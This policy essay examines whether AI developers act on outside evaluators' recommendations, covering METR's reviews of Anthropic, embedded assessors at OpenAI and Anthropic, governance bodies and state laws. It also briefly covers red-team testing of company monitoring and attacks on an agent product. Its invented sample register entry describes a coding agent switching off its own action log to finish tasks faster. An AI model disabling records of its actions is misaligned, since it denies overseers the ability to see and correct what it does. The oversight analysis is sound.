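Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them since October 2025. METR mostly judges whether the argument is sound, so the reviews have no numbered list of requests to count.

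One review, however, shows a company revising a document after outsiders read it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of that argument, one based on the report as first received and one that allowed for planned changes. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report accordingly, though not necessarily in the same words. It added an appendix comparing the two reviews and advised readers to use the original.

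At that stage Anthropic had accepted the changes but not yet published them. Readers could at least compare METR's opinion before and after the changes, which OpenAI's confidentiality rules had made harder in the gpt-oss case.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also privately gave METR a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public report. Answering a reviewer's questions shows cooperation but is not evidence that the company will follow the reviewer's advice.

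METR and Anthropic disagreed more clearly about the next report, from August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about wording. Anthropic's public report described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested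 that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

Changing those words would take a minute, but it could harm a company if the new wording suggested that its models had crossed a safety threshold. Meta usually accepts its Oversight Board's requests to change wording, but those changes rarely have such consequences.

### Flaws that engineers can reproduce

Developers seem more willing to act when an evaluator shows them a specific security flaw. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of a session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological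 misuse, and OpenAI said that some of these led to engineering fixes. Also in September 2025, Anthropic reported that it had patched weaknesses and restructured part of its safeguards because of the two organizations' findings.

Both institutes are government bodies, but the companies invited the tests and had no duty to act on the results. A report of a security hole is also clearly a request to close it.

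Advice to fix a vulnerability is easy to follow because the company's engineers can repeat the attack themselves, and the fix protects the company's customers as well as the public. A request to publish risk thresholds has neither advantage.

These examples come from the companies, which had an incentive to publicise quick fixes. Calculating an uptake rate would also require knowing which flaws the institutes reported but the companies did not fix. Similar information is missing for METR's work at Anthropic, where a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders would need to know how many of these Anthropic fixed, and how soon, to judge its response.

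### What embedded assessors may publish

The gpt-oss reviewers worked from documents and a one-hour meeting. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting evaluators to their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

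OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organisations, whose assignments differ considerably. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who plan to use its findings to make improvements, so its role resembles that of the consultants in the textile experiment. OpenAI might well follow much of Goodfire's advice, though the public might see little of it.

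The published terms differ most on access and redaction.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with employee-like access | Six weeks with selected models and internal tests | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope |
| Who publishes | METR, without a company veto | Transluce, with editorial control | Apollo, in two reports |
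| What the company can keep out | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Can the evaluator explain the effect on its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even narrow redactions can remove most of the key evidence from a review. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

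Readers can see that evidence is missing, but they must trust METR's account of what it contained. If METR ever recommends a change based on redacted evidence and the company refuses, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the refusal is reasonable.

Transluce will give its complete findings, including any parts left out of the public version, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. An OpenAI manager who rejects Transluce's advice would have to expect the board to find out, even if the public never did.

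Companies may also get time to act before a report appears. In September, OpenAI asked assessors to let it fix problems before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for security holes, which attackers could exploit if they were disclosed before being fixed. It should also make the company's record look better, because readers will learn of some problems only after the company has fixed them.

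### No promise to answer

Transluce's published terms cover access, payment, staffing, disputes and publication, but they don't require OpenAI to respond to recommendations. Anthropic likewise promised its evaluators access and the public a report, but not an answer to each request. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, often struggles to get internal data, but Meta must reply to its recommendations within 60 days.

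Transluce can ask for more access during its stay at OpenAI, and it plans to report what it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined. Readers will be able to calculate how often OpenAI granted more access, but not how often it changed anything on the evaluators' advice.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the pilots began that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions, or if evaluators lack access or resources. Apollo recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Disputes would then be easier to follow, because the company would have to defend, correct or drop any claim that an evaluator disproved.

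The access OpenAI gives outside evaluators is already disputed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outsiders employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them doing so.

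A company can easily set aside advice based on an inconclusive result such as "we could not rule this out", especially if the company decided what the evaluators could look at. However, Apollo Research secured the right to explain such limits on its access in public, and used its openness about its conditions as a selling point for the pilot. Readers who know about the limits are less likely to mistake an inconclusive report for one that found no problems.

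### Who pays the evaluators

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment.

Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. The company said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that both expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

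The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to take this problem seriously, since auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit. A firm as large as Accenture may depend less on any one client than those auditors did. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in businesses trusting the technology.

An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because if it offends a developer, it could lose access to models it can't study in any other way. Most of METR's assessments since 2023 have needed a developer's cooperation. The exceptions include assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

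### The October 2026 dismissals

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced the embedded assessments, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

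The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders have not seen the messages or the investigation's full findings, so they can't tell who is right about the rules. A developer needs to control what information leaves the company, since evaluators handle unreleased models and trade secrets. But the dismissals could make employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. An employee who is unsure what they are allowed to share may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator as little as possible.

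Evaluators learn from company staff which tests are weak and which incidents deserve a closer look. Without that help, they would probably make fewer and vaguer recommendations. The share of recommendations that OpenAI adopts might even rise, because evaluators wouldn't know to make some of the requests it would have refused.

The November agreements create a formal channel for such conversations. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar its team from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

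## What this implies for advisory bodies at AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside evaluators into their offices without promising to respond to the evaluators' recommendations. A developer that wanted this advice to have more effect could set itself a deadline for responding, pay reviewers from an independent fund or let them publish freely. The evidence for these measures is uneven and mostly comes from other industries. Some bodies that already oversee AI developers have powers that ordinary advisers lack.

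### Bodies that do more than advise

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does more than advise, because it chooses directors. It can elect and remove a majority of the company's board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale. The trustees own no shares, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other three as the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist. A fifth seat is empty.

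The Trust has less control than this suggests. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post from early October, loops (2026) counted seven seats on Anthropic's board, four of them for the Trust to fill. One of those four had been vacant since May, so the Trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive could break a tie, so the Trust did not have a majority in practice. After the share sale, the seven co-founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

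A smaller power of the Trust may matter more for outside reviewers. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, to let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. A company that picks its own reviewers can avoid those likely to criticize it, and the Trust can now object if Anthropic does this.

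OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes the committee's role as overseeing how OpenAI manages risk. Christiano joined the committee in September 2026 and warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low.

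External reviewers can bring their findings to the Trust and the committee, two powerful bodies that are not external reviewers themselves. Transluce, for example, can send the committee findings that OpenAI keeps out of the public version of its report. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter about their dismissals to the committee and two other bodies because all three are responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how often either company does what its overseers ask, since neither the Trust nor the committee is known to publish a list of its requests.

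### Proposals for ethics boards and audits

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company faces when it creates an ethics board: what the board does, its legal form, who its members are, how it makes decisions and what resources it has. The paper's arguments rest on examples, and it does not measure which designs work best.

The main trade-off for advisory bodies is between independence and information. A board inside the company can learn more about how the company works, but managers can disband it, and its members have little protection if they make unwelcome recommendations. An outside board is more independent, and the company can sign a contract that makes the board's decisions binding. Even then, the worst legal consequence of ignoring a decision is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies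 to accept an outside board with the power to bind them. They also warn that a company's other teams may assess risks less carefully if they assume the board is doing it for them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check the leading developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole company, including models used only internally and how the company makes safety decisions.

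They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon, which would require giving auditors more access so that they rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

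Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Each audit report would contain recommendations, but none of the proposal's eight design principles requires the company to respond to them. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work if developers adopted the proposal. That is a reason to scrutinize the case for more auditing, though these contributors also know better than most what access an evaluator needs.

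Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. That would be regulation or something close to it. Until such a system exists, Anthropic suggests that independent bodies could review the arguments voluntarily.

### What the laws ask for

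The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories promise to add tests by qualified independent evaluators to their own. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator.

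California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to hire any.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and takes a similar approach to outside review. As adopted, none of the three texts required companies to answer an evaluator's recommendations one by one, though later changes may have altered the details.

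A developer could still use California's SB 53 to make its promise more credible. The law lets the state seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its published framework. If the framework said that the company would answer every recommendation within 60 days, missing the deadline could lead to penalties. The promise would have to be in the framework that SB 53 covers, though. Anthropic, for instance, has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not count.

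### How good the evidence is

The table grades the evidence for eight features of an advisory body. "Experiment" means a study assigned the feature, or a package that included it, at random. "Large sample" means a study compared hundreds of decisions or more across many firms. "One record" means the evidence is the history of one adviser or set of advisers with one organisation.

| Feature | Best evidence | Grade | AI bodies that have it |
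|---|---|---|---|
| Public duty to respond by a deadline | Meta's answers to the Oversight Board | One record | Only the Oversight Board |
| Written test of completion | The same | One record | Only the Oversight Board |
| Outside verification | Gujarat pollution audits | Experiment, but on compulsory audits | METR for gpt-oss; embedded assessors, within their scope |
| Advice before the decision | Axon and face recognition; FDA committees | Single case; one record | METR for gpt-oss; OpenAI's safety committee |
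| Low cost and narrow scope | Energy audits; help for Indian textile firms | Large sample; experiment | METR for gpt-oss |
| Secure funding and tenure | Gujarat audits; Google's and DeepMind's closed councils | Experiment on funding; single cases on tenure | The Oversight Board and Anthropic's Trust, in part |
| Right to publish | Axon's drone; Meta's filters | Single cases | The Oversight Board; METR at Anthropic; Apollo and Transluce, with limits |
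| Regulator or investor behind the advice | Advertising rulings; shareholder votes | Large samples, without random assignment | None directly, though Anthropic's Trust can replace directors |

The grades measure how strong the studies are, not how closely their subjects resemble an AI developer. A well-run experiment on Indian factories may be a worse guide to how OpenAI would treat its reviewers' advice than a single case study of a similar company.

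### Answers and tests of completion

The clearest benefit of requiring a company to respond to its reviewers is that outsiders can count how often it acts on their advice. Outsiders could hardly have studied Meta's record with the Oversight Board if Meta had not been required to respond within 60 days. It is unclear whether the requirement also makes companies follow more advice, because nobody has compared Meta with a similar company that had no such requirement. OpenAI had none, and it implemented 47% of METR's gpt-oss recommendations.

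A developer that copies Meta's 60-day deadline for responding to its Oversight Board's recommendations should make two changes. First, it should add a deadline for a final yes or no, because Meta can meet the 60-day deadline by saying that it is assessing feasibility and then go on assessing for years. Second, it should set a shorter deadline for some advice about AI models, because 60 days can be too long. If a reviewer reports a flaw a month before a launch, the response should be due before the launch.

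If reviewers write down what counts as completing a recommendation, anyone can see when a company has fallen short, as Meta did on four transparency recommendations it had marked complete. To write a usable test, reviewers need to know what the company can measure. Shiffman and colleagues recommend starting from the data a company already has, because the Oversight Board requested some data that Meta did not track.

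Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out safety goals that the company says are "not hard commitments" and that it will grade its progress on in public. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of them. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, which it could do even if none of the projects succeeded. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the roadmaps and risk reports for improving transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. An outside reviewer could strengthen the roadmap by writing the tests for its goals or by grading the results.

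### Verification that lasts

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that checking auditors' work makes them report more honestly, but weaker evidence that verification would make an AI developer follow advice it can refuse without a legal penalty.

The access needed to check whether a company followed a recommendation depends on the recommendation. METR could use OpenAI's published paper to check whether the company had followed METR's six urgent recommendations on gpt-oss. But if a reviewer asks a company to stop AI agents from tampering with their own activity logs, someone has to test the fix by attempting the tampering on the company's internal systems. A reviewer whose six-week visit has ended can no longer do that, so the original agreement should include a return visit.

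Companies can also undo changes after an outsider has verified them. Nine years later, the Indian textile firms had dropped about half of their new practices. An AI developer could lose a fix within months by replacing the model it applied to. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The verification of a recommendation could likewise lapse whenever the company releases a major new model, until someone checks again.

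### Making advice easier to follow

Axon's response on face recognition suggests that advice works best before a company has committed itself. Schuett and colleagues add that a board will be unable to respond properly to an emergency if it can meet at short notice only when the company asks it to.

In large samples, American factories were more likely to adopt cheap energy-saving projects than expensive ones. The narrow scope of METR's recommendations probably helped OpenAI adopt them within 14 business days. But asking for less just to get more advice adopted would not make anyone safer.

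It is better to make the same request easier to carry out. A reviewer can split a broad demand into separate changes and put the most important first. The company can assign engineers to the work, or pay the reviewer to stay and help. The Indian textile experiment supports the last option, because firms adopted many more practices when consultants stayed on after diagnosing the problems. It is the only experiment among the table's sources in which firms could refuse the advice, so practical help may deserve more attention than most features usually proposed for ethics boards. Goodfire's work with OpenAI's researchers is the closest current example of such help.

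Helpers should not also verify the results. A consultant who has spent four months on a fix will want it to have worked.

### Funding, tenure and access

No AI developer has an arrangement like Gujarat's central fund for paying auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties and standardise contracts so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a cooling-off period when people move between developers and auditors. OpenAI has protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors.

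The evidence on tenure consists of single cases, such as Google's council, which lasted nine days. Schuett and colleagues suggest that members should be removable only by a special majority and for a special reason, never for the substance of their decisions. They also think a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members. Anthropic's trustees do this, according to loops, but their terms last only one year.

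Protecting members from removal achieves little if the company can close the whole body. A developer could partly guard against this by paying several years' costs into an irrevocable trust like the Oversight Board's. Schuett and colleagues note that an outside board could also serve several companies, which would let the board build expertise and the companies share its costs. Any one company would then find it harder to shut the board down.

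METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it needs secure access more than secure income. A developer could promise to give an evaluator six months' notice before ending its access and to publish the reason. This would restrict the developer very little unless it wanted to remove a critic quickly.

### Publication and the power behind it

The cases of Meta's filters and Axon's drone suggest that publicity makes advice harder to refuse. Levit's model of activist investors gives a reason to expect that being able to go public helps advisers even if they don't do so.

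Reviewers' right to publish should cover their findings, their recommendations and the company's responses. Reviewers also need to be able to say what a published review leaves out. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence the public cannot see, which helps readers decide how far to trust a redacted review.

Companies probably also follow advice more often when someone has the power to act against those who ignore it, although the records of advertising rulings and shareholder votes can't show how much difference this makes. Anthropic's Trust could in principle replace directors who ignored good safety advice, but that would be a drastic response to one unanswered recommendation, and there is no known case of the Trust threatening it. The Trust may be more useful if it regularly asks directors for a list of overdue recommendations. The same list could go to the board's safety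 and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives the committee's members as the directors Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

Customers and insurers could apply more routine pressure. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require audits of the AI they buy and insist on explicit insurance against AI risks. An insurer could then charge more while a serious recommendation remained open.

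### Objections

Publicity may make advice less candid. A reviewer may soften a warning to avoid causing alarm, and employees may tell reviewers less if their words could become public. A company could limit this by publishing only the final request and its response, keeping discussions and drafts private, and withholding security flaws until it has fixed them. A reviewer who knows that the final text will be public may still write it more cautiously, and nobody has measured how much candour is lost.

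Like publicity, unclear rules can threaten candour. Korbak and colleagues argue that their dismissals left OpenAI's staff unsure which dealings with outsiders were normal work and which could get them fired. OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals, but both sides could accept written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator.

Binding advice raises a different worry, because directors have legal duties to use their own judgement. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the law may limit how much power a company can hand to an ethics board. This is some reason to doubt binding boards, but it counts much less against a duty to respond, which lets directors refuse advice as long as they explain why. A company that wants binding advice could have a contract that lets directors override the ethics board with a majority as large as the one that adopted the advice, an option Schuett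 and colleagues mention. Anthropic's Trust avoids part of the problem by choosing the directors and leaving the decisions to them.

Setting a target, such as implementing 80% of recommendations, would be a mistake because reviewers and managers could meet it by agreeing on easy requests or a narrower scope.

Publishing the rate is still useful if readers can see what was counted. The reviewer should rank its recommendations by importance before the company responds, so that readers can tell if the company accepted minor ones but refused the most important. The reviewer should also list the subjects the company put off limits. Reviewers could still be timid in their rankings, but outsiders would have a specific ranking to criticise.

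### A sample register entry

A public register would combine these features with little effort. In the example entry below, the developer, Larkfield AI, and the nonprofit reviewer, the Tern Institute, are both invented. Larkfield is about to release an AI agent that writes and runs code for customers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 2026-07 |
| Reviewer and funding | Tern Institute. Larkfield provides access but no payment. |
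| Date issued | March 2, 2026 |
| Decision affected | Release of the coding agent, planned for April 15, 2026 |
| Request | Prevent the agent from editing, deleting or switching off the log of its own actions. |
| Reason | In 3 of 50 trial tasks, the agent switched off the log to finish faster. |
| Reviewer's priority | High: complete before release |
| Test of completion | Tern makes 200 attempts to get the agent to tamper with the log. All must fail, and at least 190 must alert Larkfield's staff within 10 minutes. |
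| Answer due | April 1, 2026 |
| Company's answer | March 27, 2026: accepted in full, for completion by April 10 |
| Reason for any refusal or change | None |
| Company's status | April 10, 2026: complete |
| Reviewer's status | April 13, 2026: partly implemented |
| Evidence | Tern ran the test on Larkfield's systems. All 200 attempts failed, but only 188 raised an alert in time. |
| Information withheld | The methods Tern used, until October 13, 2026 |
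| Effect on users | Not yet known. Larkfield will publish the number of real tampering attempts every three months. |
| Next check | October 13, 2026, or before the next major model, whichever is sooner |
| Changes to this entry | None since April 13, 2026 |

Larkfield says the work is complete, and Tern says it is partial because the alerts narrowly missed the agreed standard. A reader can see that the most dangerous part of the problem is gone, that the alerts need a little more work, and that Larkfield had this result two days before the planned release. A register with a single status field would have had room for only one of the two assessments.

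The entry also shows that the recommendation was accepted in full but only partly implemented, with outside verification. It would therefore count as a failure unless the rate includes partial implementation.

Numbering recommendations prevents arguments over how many were made. Shiffman and colleagues report that the Oversight Board counted 242 recommendations when Meta counted 243, because the earliest ones had no numbers. The lack of numbering also makes OpenAI's and METR's totals for gpt-oss harder to reconcile.

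Someone outside the company should also keep a copy of the register. DeepMind Health's reviewers lost their role when the company reorganised, and a list on a company's website can disappear just as easily. If Tern or a university library kept a copy, outsiders could still find out what happened to recommendation 2026-07 after Larkfield ended the arrangement.
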